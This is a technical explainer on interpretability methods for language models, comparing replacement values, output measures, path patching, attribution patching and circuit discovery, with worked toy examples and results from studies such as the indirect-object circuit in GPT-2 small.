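All four corruptions identified a shared core of components. Replacing amino acids with similar ones gave the smallest set, and the sets from the other corruptions contained most of it. This is roughly what we'd expect from the toy model. Masking removes every other property of the amino acids along with the match between the two copies, so more components have a difference to transmit. Pomerants and colleagues interpret the result a little differently, as evidence that the similar replacements rank the relevant components better. Both readings fit the data, and the study doesn't test whether the extra components respond to the extra differences.

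To check the pairs themselves, they also applied the same corruptions to a stretch of the protein at an equal distance on the other side of the hidden amino acid. This harmed the predictions far less, so the effect came from damaging the repeated segment rather than the protein in general.

The choice of comparison mattered more in *CircuitSteer* (2026), which looked for features (directions in a model's activations, not heads) that distinguish one set of prompts from another in Gemma 2-2B. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, the prompts were multiple-choice questions. When the comparison set was ordinary web or encyclopedia text, the search failed completely, and steering the model with the result had no effect. That text differed from the questions in format as well as in sycophancy, so the method couldn't separate the two differences. Drawing new random splits of the original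 prompts made almost no difference to the results.

Even the size of the change to the input can matter. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) added noise of varying strength to GPT-2 small's inputs and found that increasing the noise changed which components were identified as important.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow pairs for exploration because such pairs help pin down what each component tracks. They add that narrow pairs make denoising more sensitive, so it finds heads it would otherwise miss, and make noising less sensitive, so fewer heads show an effect. To confirm a hypothesis about which heads perform a task, they recommend a wide set of prompts that varies everything the hypothesis mentions. Following this advice in the toy model, we would find A with pairs that differ only in slot 3, then use random pairs and discover that A alone doesn't explain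 the output.

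## How far does the score depend on the replacement value and the output measure?

Two researchers can ablate the same head on the same prompts and reach opposite conclusions if one replaces the head's output with zeros and the other replaces it with the head's average output. They can also disagree about the same patch if one measures the logit difference and the other measures the probability of the answer.

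### A head that always writes the same thing

Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit difference on every input. Zero ablation removes this contribution, so Δ = −3. The head's average output also adds 3, so mean ablation gives Δ = 0. Patching also gives Δ = 0, whichever input the new output comes from.

A second head adds 5 on half of the inputs and 1 on the other half, so its average is also 3. The table shows Δ for both heads on an input where the second head adds 5.

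| Replacement | Head that always adds 3 | Head that adds 5 here |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −3 | −5 |
| Average over the dataset | 0 | −2 |
| Output on an input where the second head adds 1 | 0 | −4 |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) studies heads that emerge when developers train language models to reason. It splits a head's output into its average over a reference dataset and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both parts, and mean ablation removes only the variation. Both parts matter to someone who wants to delete the head to save computation, but only the variation matters for finding the heads that distinguish the Eiffel Tower from the Colosseum, because the average is the same for both inputs.

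### Which question does each replacement answer?

| Replacement | Question |
|---|---|
| Zero | What happens if the head contributes nothing at all? |
| Average over a dataset | What happens if the head's output stops varying with the input? |
| Output on a randomly drawn input (resampling) | What happens if the head's output describes some other input? |
| Output on a contrastive input | Does the chosen difference between the two inputs affect the answer through this head? |
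| Clean output, inserted into a run with noisy token embeddings | Can this head bring back the answer after noise has obscured the key words? |
| Optimal constant | How well could the rest of the model do with no information from this head? |

In the noise method, the researcher adds random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the key tokens, which distorts everything the later layers receive, and then restores one head's clean output. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the result is very sensitive to the amount of noise. With slightly less noise, the model may still give the right answer, leaving nothing to restore.

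The result of mean ablation depends on the dataset used to compute the average. If every prompt in that dataset ends just before a name, a head that signals an upcoming name will have that signal in its average output, so mean ablation doesn't remove it. The average can also reveal the input. When prompts differ in length, only the longest one reaches the last position, so the average there is just the head's output on that prompt. Li and Janson (2024) avoided this in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* by pooling the later positions.

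### The optimal constant

Li and Janson argue that replacing a head's output can do damage by deletion, which removes information the model needed, or by spoofing, which adds misleading information. Spoofing can make the input look like a different one or combine signals that never occur together.

The score depends on whether the replacement value removes a component's information or substitutes information from another input. For example, a model might have two possible inputs and rely entirely on one component to tell them apart. Removing the component's information should make the model give each answer a probability of 50%. Replacing the component's output with its output on the other input makes the model certain of the wrong answer. The KL divergence from the original prediction is ln 2 (about 0.69) in the first case and infinite in the second.

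To keep spoofing to a minimum, they replace the output with whichever constant does the least damage:

a* = argmin over a of E_{x∼D} [ KL( M(x) ‖ M(x; a) ) ]

M(x) is the model's normal prediction for input x, M(x; a) is its prediction when the head outputs the constant a, and D is the dataset. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the average and improve it by gradient descent.

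They also prove that no other replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average than the optimal constant. A random replacement's expected damage is an average over the constants it draws from, so it can't be lower than the damage from the least harmful of them. Zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling all choose the replacement independently of the input, so on this account any damage they do beyond the optimal constant's is spoofing.

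A head's average output is the optimal constant replacement if the rest of the model is linear in that output and the researcher measures squared error, but real models are far from linear. For example, a head that outputs +3 on half of the inputs and −3 on the rest has an average of 0, which it never produces, and later layers may respond to that value in unexpected ways.

Li and Janson acknowledge that the optimal constant may not eliminate spoofing, because every possible value may carry some information for the model. The optimal constant also fails to measure constant contributions. The head that always adds 3 scores 0, because the best constant is what it already outputs.

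### How far do the methods disagree?

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small with the indirect-object task, in which the model has to name Mary as the person who gets the milk from John. They ablated each head and each MLP separately, and again measured damage as the KL divergence from the original prediction. They made the contrastive inputs by replacing the names with random ones and keeping the rest of the sentence.

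| Replacement | Mean damage | Optimal constant's damage as a share of this method's (median component) | Rank correlation with contrastive inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.058 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Average | 0.041 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampling | 0.056 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Contrastive input | 0.030 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zero ablation thus does roughly nine times as much damage as the optimal constant, resampling six times and mean ablation three times. The mean damage of these three methods differs by a factor of 1.4 at most, but a few components with very large effects could dominate those means. The median shares suggest that zero ablation often does about three times as much damage as mean ablation, although they compare each method only with the optimal constant.

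The rank correlations matter more for finding important heads, because a method that overestimated every effect by the same factor would still rank the heads correctly. The ranking from zero ablation correlates least with the ranking from contrastive patching.

Changing the replacement value sometimes reverses the result. A May 2026 experiment on Gemma 2-2B used 2,000 sequences in which a word pair A B appears and A appears again a little later, so the model should predict B. The experimenter trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after layer 12. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses a model's activations as features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature responded to the second occurrence of a word or phrase. The experimenter then ablated heads in that layer one at a time and recorded how much the feature's activation changed.

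| Head in layer 12 | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Zero ablation alone suggests that head 3 is the source of the feature, but under mean ablation no head appears to support it. The experimenter suspects that zeros push the model into a state it never met in training. Head 3 may also contribute a constant, like the head that always adds 3. The mean came from the same 2,000 sequences, all of which contain a repetition, so if head 3 signals repetition on all of them, mean ablation would preserve some of that signal. The mean-ablation result therefore doesn't show that head 3 is irrelevant to the feature.

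The experiment covers one layer of one model and measures an internal feature, not the model's answer. The autoencoder keeps only the 100 strongest features at each position, so a feature can also drop out because others have grown stronger. Resampling might have helped explain the disagreement, but the experimenter didn't run it. Ablating head 6 reduced a second feature, which responds to parallel phrasing, by about 30% under both methods, so even in this layer the choice of method didn't always matter.

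In other studies, the choice of replacement value made little difference. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five heads from Llama 3.1-8B lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, by 40.6 points with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation. Removing five random heads lowered it by about 6 points. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examined how a language model learns from examples to give sums that are one too high. Zero ablation, mean ablation and patching from ordinary addition prompts each made the model go back to adding correctly 100% of the time.

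Both studies removed several heads at once, chosen for their large effects, and counted correct answers. Once accuracy reaches 0% or 100%, it can't show any further difference between the methods. Their agreement is reassuring about the group of heads, but the methods could still disagree about a single head with a moderate effect.

### States the model never enters by itself

The most common objection to ablation is that it puts the model in a state it would never enter on a real input. The model wasn't trained on such states, so we may learn little from its response about how it normally works. Replacing a head's output with zeros is the obvious example, but replacing it with noise or an average can cause the same problem.

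Zhang and Nanda found signs of this with Gaussian noise. In the indirect-object task, GPT-2 small has three "name mover" heads, which attend to a name and copy it to the output. On clean prompts, these heads gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt by swapping in the other name, the heads attended to that name in the same way. With noise, their attention was split between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21.

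Zhang and Nanda then restored the clean outputs of a group of earlier heads that steer the name movers. After the name swap, this fully recovered the logit difference (a recovery of 1.04), but after noise it recovered only about half (0.49). The noise had apparently disrupted something else that the name movers depend on. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative.

Patching from a real input reduces the problem of unnatural activations but doesn't eliminate it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric argument. Suppose that all natural activations lie within a circle of radius r around the origin, and that one input gives the point (r, 0) and another gives (0, r). Combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (r, r), which lies outside the circle even though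 each coordinate is normal on its own. Patching a single head does much the same when it combines that head's output on the source input with the outputs of the other heads in the layer on the destination input.

Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that stays inactive on natural inputs. A pernicious departure can produce the expected answer and so be mistaken for confirmation.

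In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested ways to detect when an intervention produces the expected answer by the wrong route. They added artificial pathways to four language models. These pathways are inactive on ordinary prompts but can switch on when an intervention pushes the model into an unusual state, so Liu and Chen knew which interventions had taken the wrong route. The obvious warning sign, an activation's distance from its nearest natural neighbors, was little help, and on a pronoun task it performed worse than chance in every model.

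Liu and Chen also looked for the problem in the unmodified models. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on later neurons activating outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one method on one task, but they had deliberately barred that method from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal. These results are mildly reassuring for ordinary patching, but Liu and Chen changed the residual stream, not individual heads, and didn't test zero ablation. Their check can also miss unusual combinations of neurons that are each within their normal range.

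*Thinking Sparks!* partially defends zero ablation. It found that mean ablation distinguished poorly between groups of heads, so it used zeros and interpreted a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the group when the alternative is complete removal. Zeroing puts the model in an unnatural state, which is an objection to claims about what a head does in normal operation but not to this narrower claim.

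### Token replacement against Gaussian noise

Zhang and Nanda describe their study as the first systematic look at how such choices affect activation patching. Their main comparison used 500 indirect-object prompts on GPT-2 small. They corrupted each prompt only at the second mention of the repeated name, either replacing it with the other name or adding noise to its embedding. They then restored each head's clean output in turn and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean effect across all heads.

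The table shows which measures detected each head. Restoring the heads marked "harmful" lowered the score, so these heads seem to make the correct answer less likely.

| Head | Token replacement | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5, 7.9 and 8.6 | All three measures | All three measures |
| 8.10 and 9.9 | All three measures | Logit difference only |
| 3.0 | None | Logit difference and probability |
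| 10.7 (harmful) | All three measures | All three measures |
| 11.10 (harmful) | Logit difference and KL divergence | All three measures |
| 0.10 (harmful) | None | Probability and KL divergence |

Zhang and Nanda emphasize that the two corruptions detect different heads whichever measure they use, but with the logit difference, the results differ only in head 3.0. The disagreements are larger with the other two measures, where patching with noise fails to detect heads 8.10 and 9.9 and makes head 0.10 look harmful. Earlier work on the task, however, had found that 0.10 helps by signaling that a name is repeated. Zhang and Nanda saw that this head's usual attention pattern largely disappeared under noise.

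Every combination of method and measure missed at least two of the three name movers (heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0). When Zhang and Nanda instead left the last name alone and replaced the first two with unrelated names, most combinations found all three but no longer found the earlier heads that steer them. In this task, the choice of tokens to corrupt mattered more than the choice between replacement and noise.

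The results of the two corruptions differed more on the greater-than task, where the model should complete prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a number above 45. With the logit difference, token replacement detected five heads and noise detected eight. Three heads (7.10, 9.1 and 10.4) were on both lists. Token replacement detected none of the heads that were marked as harmful with noise. Zhang and Nanda consider the token-replacement results more credible, partly because studies with more elaborate methods had also found four of the five heads.

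The two-standard-deviation rule probably exaggerates some of these differences, because a head just below the cutoff counts as a miss. The strongest heads were often stable. On a third task, completing the documentation of a Python function, two heads in a four-layer model appeared under both corruptions and all three measures.

### What has later work changed?

Zhang and Nanda recommended token replacement and the logit difference, and both have held up fairly well. Li and Janson's results support contrastive inputs, which do almost as little damage as the optimal constant at the median component. But their average damage across components is about eight times that of the optimal constant, so they seem to add misleading information for some components. The tokens in the two inputs must also line up, which rules out some natural comparisons, such as "Paris is a city in the country of" with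 "Paris is not a city in the country of".

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compared replacement values by how well they helped to find a circuit, a set of components and connections that performs a task. The comparison used a fast approximation to patching. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, circuits found with contrastive inputs had an error of 0.03, compared with 0.29 for averages, 0.30 for optimal constants and 0.75 for random circuits.

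Mueller and colleagues expected this advantage because their evaluation also used contrastive inputs. One of their tests avoided that bias by using a model trained to contain a known circuit. On that model, averages scored 0.78, optimal constants 0.77 and contrastive inputs 0.73, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. These differences are small and come from one artificial model, but they don't support the idea that contrastive inputs are always best.

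### The same effect on different measures

Suppose a patch raises the logit difference between the correct answer and its only alternative by 2. The table shows how the same patch affects other measures from three starting points.

| Logit difference | Change in log-probability | Probability of the correct answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 → −6 | +2.00 | 0.03% → 0.25% | No → no |
| −1 → +1 | +1.00 | 27% → 73% | No → yes |
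| +4 → +6 | +0.02 | 98.2% → 99.8% | Yes → yes |

The head does the same thing in every row, but probability shows a large effect only in the middle one. Log-probability works well when the answer is unlikely but saturates once the model is confident, because a probability can't rise above 100%. Accuracy changes only if the patch crosses the threshold between wrong and right. If ten heads each contribute a little, accuracy can show an effect for the one that happens to change the answer and none for the other nine.

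Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend continuous measures for finding heads. They consider accuracy better for confirming that a complete set of heads performs the task, because that test checks whether the model gets the answer right.

Probability can also miss heads that make the original answer less likely. After token replacement in the indirect-object task, the average probability of the original answer was only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. Restoring head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, which was below the detection cutoff of about 0.027, but the logit difference did detect this head. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with random ones, the probability fell to 0.0005, and this measure missed both harmful heads, which the logit difference still detected.

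The measure can also change how concentrated an effect seems to be at one token. In a study of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda patched MLPs at different tokens of the subject, such as the name of a landmark. With token replacement, the total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times the effect at its middle tokens when they measured probability, but 1.22 times when they measured the logit difference.

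Output measures that are linear in the logits tend to agree. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) compared three such measures (the correct answer's logit, the corrupted answer's logit and the difference between the two) and found that the results did not differ significantly.

KL divergence compares the whole output distribution with that of a reference run, so it can detect effects on answers that the researcher didn't think to include. But it may pick up changes unrelated to the task, and a distance from one run doesn't show the direction of a change. Suppose the clean answer is "Paris", the corrupted answer is "Rome" and a patch makes the model answer "London". The output has moved far from the corrupted run but no closer to the clean one.

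*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a study of how added vectors make language models refuse requests, deals with this by subtracting the distance to the clean run from the distance to the corrupted run. This measure gave similar results to the logit difference, which remained the paper's main measure.

### When damage looks like recovery

Heads that raise the logits of both answers equally do not change the logit difference. This helps when asking why the model chooses Mary over John, but the measure misses any head that makes the model expect a name at all.

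The logit difference can also rise when a patch makes the clean prompt's answer less likely. Suppose that on the corrupted prompt "The Colosseum is in", the model gives "Rome" a probability of 80% and "Paris" 4%, a logit difference of −3. A patch then disrupts the later layers so badly that the model spreads its probability over thousands of words, with 1% each for "Rome" and "Paris". The logit difference is now 0, so Δ = +3. If the clean logit difference is +3, recovery is 0.5, which suggests that the head restored half of the answer, even though "Paris" has become less likely and the patch may have carried no information about the Eiffel Tower.

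Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this is a particular risk in corrupted runs, where the model usually favors the wrong answer, because almost any damage that flattens the output lowers that answer's log-probability most. They advise checking the two answers separately. In the example, the log-probability of "Paris" falls by 1.4, which shows that the recovery is false.

In a clean run, the same damage lowers the logit difference, as losing a helpful head would. Checking the answers separately helps less there, because the correct answer becomes less likely in either case. Distinguishing the two requires comparisons with other heads and other tasks, but Huang found in GPT-2 that floor effects can distort those comparisons too.

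## How do researchers get from single-head scores to a set of heads?

A ranking of heads by score doesn't show how the heads work together, or whether it leaves out heads that do the same job. In the best-known attempt to get from scores to a full explanation, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced most of GPT-2 small's performance on the indirect-object task to a circuit of 26 of its 144 heads.

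### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues used prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these prompts, the logit difference between the right name and the repeated name averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

For each prompt, they made a reference input with the same wording but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". They patched from these reference inputs, and they ablated a head by replacing its output with its average over the same inputs. An average over the original prompts would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice.

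A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the other. The 26 heads fall into seven classes, which together seem to do roughly this.

| Class | Heads | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
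| Induction heads | 4 | Signal the same repetition, using what the previous-token heads recorded |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry this signal to the last position and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the name when the name movers are missing |

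The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, here John. To check that the name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors of individual names through each head's value and output matrices and on to the logits. For all three name movers, the input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

### Path patching

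Ordinary activation patching can show that an S-inhibition head matters, but not that it works by steering the name movers. Replacing its output changes everything downstream at once. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which passes the replaced output of one head (the sender) to one chosen receiver and keeps it from the other heads:

1. Run the original prompt and its three-name counterpart, and store the output of every head.
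2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from the counterpart, holding every other head at its stored original output. Record what the receiver would now get as input, for example the query vector of name mover 9.9.
3. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the receiver's input to the recorded one. Let everything after the receiver compute as usual, and read the logit difference.

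If the receiver is the residual stream after the last layer, step 2 already gives the sender's direct effect on the output.

Suppose an early head E writes the number 1 on the original prompt and −1 on the counterpart. Half of this number is added directly to the logit difference. A later head L reads the full number, multiplies it by 1.5 and adds the result to the logit difference. The logit difference on the original prompt is 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.

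| What changes | Logit difference | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| E's output, with everything later recomputed | −0.5 − 1.5 = −2 | −4 |
| Only what E sends straight to the output | −0.5 + 1.5 = 1 | −1 |
| Only what L reads from E | 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 | −3 |

Activation patching gives only the total of −4. Path patching splits it into a direct effect of −1 and an effect of −3 through L. The two parts add up exactly here because the toy model is linear.

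Papers define "direct" and "indirect" effects differently. Wang and colleagues let the MLPs recompute in step 2, so their "direct" effect includes paths through MLPs. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026), a study of how language models choose between singular and plural pronouns, restores all downstream components instead. It also calls the result of ordinary activation patching an "indirect effect", following causal mediation analysis, where the prompt is the cause and any effect that passes through a head is indirect. In the toy example, "direct" and "indirect" describe how a change in the head reaches the output.

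Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first used the logits as the receiver. Replacing heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, which identified them as the name movers, while replacing 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. They then used the name movers' queries as the receiver and found that four earlier heads had clear effects (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10). Patching all four at once made the name movers attend more to the first "John", so the four were named "S-inhibition" heads.

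They then used contrastive inputs to ask what these four heads transmit. Some inputs changed the names, and others swapped which name came first. The resulting logit differences roughly fit a sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 · position + 0.99 · name

"Position" is 1 if the heads carry the original information about where the repeated name first appeared, and −1 if that information is reversed. "Name" works the same way for the identity of the repeated name, and is 0 if the heads carry an unrelated name. The S-inhibition heads therefore seem to steer the name movers mainly away from a position, and only secondarily away from a name.

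Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended path patching from one sender and one receiver to any set of paths. In a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, where each layer adds its result to its input, the output is

f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

To test a hypothesis about which paths through the network matter, researchers give each of the four paths its own copy of the input x. They then feed a different input into every path that is unimportant under the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, the output shouldn't change.

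Researchers tested the textbook account of induction heads this way in a small two-layer transformer. The account scored 28% on a scale where 0% means doing no better than ignoring the induction heads and 100% means matching the model's loss on every example. Adding paths that pass through other first-layer heads raised the score to 49%. So even a well-supported account of which heads matter can leave out much of how information reaches them.

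### Testing the whole set

Wang and colleagues tested their 26 heads together by ablating all other heads and leaving the MLPs intact. The resulting circuit reached 87% of the full model's logit difference. They use "faithfulness" to mean how closely the circuit matches the full model's performance.

But a smaller circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup heads, the negative name movers and a few heads with less clear roles, was even closer to the full model. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the larger circuit's was off by 0.46. A set can therefore score well on faithfulness because it omits heads that reduce the logit difference, or because it contains only one of several routes to the answer.

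Their second test, completeness, addresses the problem of missing routes. If a model has two routes that each suffice, and the circuit contains only one, removing that route will ruin the circuit but not the model. For a subset K of the circuit, they therefore compared

| F(C without K) − F(M without K) |

where F is the average logit difference, C the circuit and M the full model. The gap was small when K was a random subset or a whole class of heads. When they searched for the worst subset, however, they found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. The smaller circuit did worse on random subsets and whole classes, and about as badly in the search.

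Their third test, minimality, checks whether every head in the circuit is needed. For each head, they looked for a set of other heads whose removal makes that head affect the logit difference. Every head then had an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference. This is a low bar, especially because they could choose a different set for each head.

They also tested this account without changing the model's internals. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, repeating Mary's name as well should cause more errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John hands over the milk, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time. This happened only 0.4% of the time when the extra sentence mentioned John instead.

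### A shortcut through the gradient

Activation patching needs one forward pass (one run of the model) for each head and each input pair. Scoring every head at every position multiplies this by the length of the prompt, and path patching repeats the search for every receiver. A gradient can replace most of these runs. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, suggests approximating the effect of a patch by

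Δ ≈ (a_source − a_destination) · ∂M/∂a

Here a is the head's output in each run, and ∂M/∂a is the gradient of the output measure M with respect to a, taken in the destination run. If a head's output changes from (1, 2) to (3, 1) and the gradient is (0.5, 0.2), the estimate is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8.

Attribution patching uses two forward passes to get the outputs and one backward pass to get the gradients for all heads at once. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes about as much compute as four forward passes, which is 30,000 times less. Nanda concedes that this comparison is a little unfair, since a researcher could first patch each head at all positions together, then patch individual positions only for the important heads.

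The method treats the rest of the network as linear. Nanda reports that this approximation works fairly well for small changes, such as replacing one head's output, but badly for large ones, such as replacing the whole residual stream. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) applies the method to the heads of a vision-language model, which takes both images and text.

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found two situations in which the shortcut misses important components. One is when a head already puts nearly all its attention on one position. The gradient through the softmax is then close to zero, even if a large change to its input would move the attention elsewhere.

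For example, suppose a head attends to two positions and the first one's score is higher by 6, so it gets 99.8% of the attention. Patching the query changes the gap to −2, which cuts the first position's share to 12%, a drop of 88 percentage points. The gradient predicts a drop of only 2 points.

The other situation arises when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 2.0 and the indirect effect is −1.8, the total is 0.2. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, giving −1.98, the estimated total is 0.02, a tenth of the true value.

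Kramár and colleagues' improved method, AtP\*, addresses both problems. When patching queries and keys, it computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only to estimate how those weights affect the output. To reduce cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. When the blocked layer carries the indirect effect, that effect no longer cancels the direct one.

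The first repair applies to queries and keys that are patched directly. Patching a head's output can still shift later heads' attention in ways the gradient doesn't capture.

Kramár and colleagues use the estimates to decide which components to actually patch, starting with the highest. This reveals components that the gradient overrates but not ones it underrates, so they also patch random subsets of the remaining components to put an upper limit on what they may have missed. On Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, the shortcut was only somewhat less effective on a random pair of prompts than on carefully matched ones. Averaging over many pairs also reduced the need for the second repair, because cancellation tends to be specific to one pair.

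Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to the patch, not to the patched component itself. If δ is the change in the head's output and H the matrix of second derivatives of M, the leading error is

½ δᵀHδ

Computing this term takes one extra backward pass. Zhang and Wang use the term to correct the original estimate, and they treat it as a warning sign when it is large compared with that estimate. They can also split the patch into several small steps and correct each one. The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

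| Model and task | Gradient alone | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

The correction works well on some tasks but hardly helps with factual recall, and in one case a single step made the estimates much worse. Zhang and Wang argue that AtP\* can't fix this kind of error, but they left AtP\* out of their comparison because it scores smaller units.

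In GPT-2, head 4.11 ranked 7th by activation patching on the indirect-object task but 27th by the gradient estimate, which understated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved it to 12th. Zhang and Wang call it a duplicate-token head, while Wang and colleagues classify it as one of the two previous-token heads. In either case, it acts early and through other heads, so the estimate must pass through many later layers.

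Gradients can also rank heads without corrupted inputs. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) computes gradients for several paraphrases of each prompt and looks for directions that the paraphrases share. In GPT-2 small, the top ten heads all belonged to the known indirect-object circuit. This ranking doesn't require choosing a contrast, but evaluating the resulting sets still involves replacing activations with corrupted ones.

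### Pruning before the search

Another way to save computation is to search fewer heads. In *APP*, Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025) combine path patching with pruning, which removes parts of a network so that it takes less computation to run. Their method, Accelerated Path Patching, first discards heads that look unimportant and then runs path patching on the rest.

Ordinary pruning scores a head by the size of its weights and its activity, and often discards heads that are active only on the task in question. Andersen and colleagues add a second score, which multiplies the size of the weights by the difference in activations between the clean and corrupted inputs of a contrastive pair. They keep any head that either score selects. A change in activity doesn't show that a head affects the answer, but they use it only to decide which heads to include in the search.

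Across five tasks and four models, pruning removed 56% of the heads on average, and the whole procedure needed 60–93% less computation than path patching alone. The sets it found recovered an average of 70.4% of the original logit difference, compared with a reported 76.0% for path patching. The 76.0% figure seems to include a few results from an earlier set of runs. The individual path patching results in the comparison average 74.6%, so the loss is probably closer to 4 percentage points than 6.

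The averages hide large differences between tasks. "Shared" is the percentage of the heads found by path patching that the faster method also found.

| Model and task | Path patching: heads, recovery | With pruning: heads, recovery | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 21, 97% | 19, 82% | 86% |
| GPT-2 large, indirect object | 193, 93% | 92, 68% | 48% |
| GPT-2 large, gendered pronouns | 73, 74% | 23, 80% | 34% |
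| Qwen2.5-7B, greater-than | 34, 79% | 62, 79% | 68% |

In the second row, pruning discarded almost half of the heads that path patching found, and no later step could restore them. In the third row, the faster method found a much smaller subset of path patching's heads that performed slightly better. Path patching can therefore include heads that the task doesn't need, so a low percentage of shared heads doesn't always mean a worse set.

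### Separate pairs for ranking, choosing and testing

When a researcher ranks a thousand heads on a small sample, some will land near the top by luck. Testing the top heads on the same sample then makes them look better than they are. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) avoid this by ranking heads on one set of input pairs and testing them on another.

The researchers studied Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model with 1,152 heads in its language part. The model is given an image of four panels in a row, each with a letter inside a shape, and answers questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" The two inputs in a pair differ in both image and question, and the researchers designed them so that each kind of information a patch might carry leads to a different letter. For example, if a patch transfers the location of the answer, the model outputs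 the letter at that location in the image it is processing. If the patch transfers the finished answer, the model outputs the letter from the other image.

To find the heads that carry the location, they proceeded as follows:

1. They patched each of the 1,152 heads separately on 200 discovery pairs, and ranked the heads by how much the patch raised the logit of the expected letter relative to the model's original answer.
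2. They patched the top K heads together on 100 validation pairs, for K = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128. A rule fixed in advance selected the smallest K that produced the expected letter in at least 80% of cases, or the best K if none did. For the single-letter questions, a second measure, based on which panel a set of previously identified heads attends to, also had to reach 80%.
3. They ran the chosen set once on 500 held-out pairs, alongside an equal number of random heads from the same layers.

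The first stage uses a continuous measure, which Heimersheim and Nanda recommend for finding heads, and the later stages count answers, which they recommend for confirming that a set is complete.

This procedure selected 16 heads that compute the location while the model reads the name of the shape. On the held-out pairs, patching them produced the expected letter in 85.9% of cases, against at most 0.1% for random heads. The same procedure found 16 "relay heads", which carry the location to the point where the model answers, and 32 "gaze heads", which use it to look up the letter. Patching the queries of the gaze heads worked in 74.0% of held-out cases, so a set the rule selects can fall below 80% on new pairs.

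Gandikota and colleagues used a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty of these percentages. They drew 500 pairs with replacement from the held-out set, recalculated the percentages, and repeated this 2,000 times. They took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. They had patched each pair in both directions, and they kept the two results together when resampling because they aren't independent. The interval covers variation between pairs, but not the possibility that other discovery pairs might have led to a different choice of heads.

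They also tested how the sets connect, using a method similar to path patching. When only the relay heads could read the patched location, the model still gave the expected letter in 89.0% of cases. When the patch stayed in place but the relay heads read the original values, the model went back to its original answer in 99.8% of cases. This is stronger evidence for a chain of heads than three separate rankings would be.

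The protocol doubles K at each step, so a set of 16 may include unnecessary heads. It can also miss a head that matters only in combination with others, because such a head can rank too low in the first stage to get into any of the sets.

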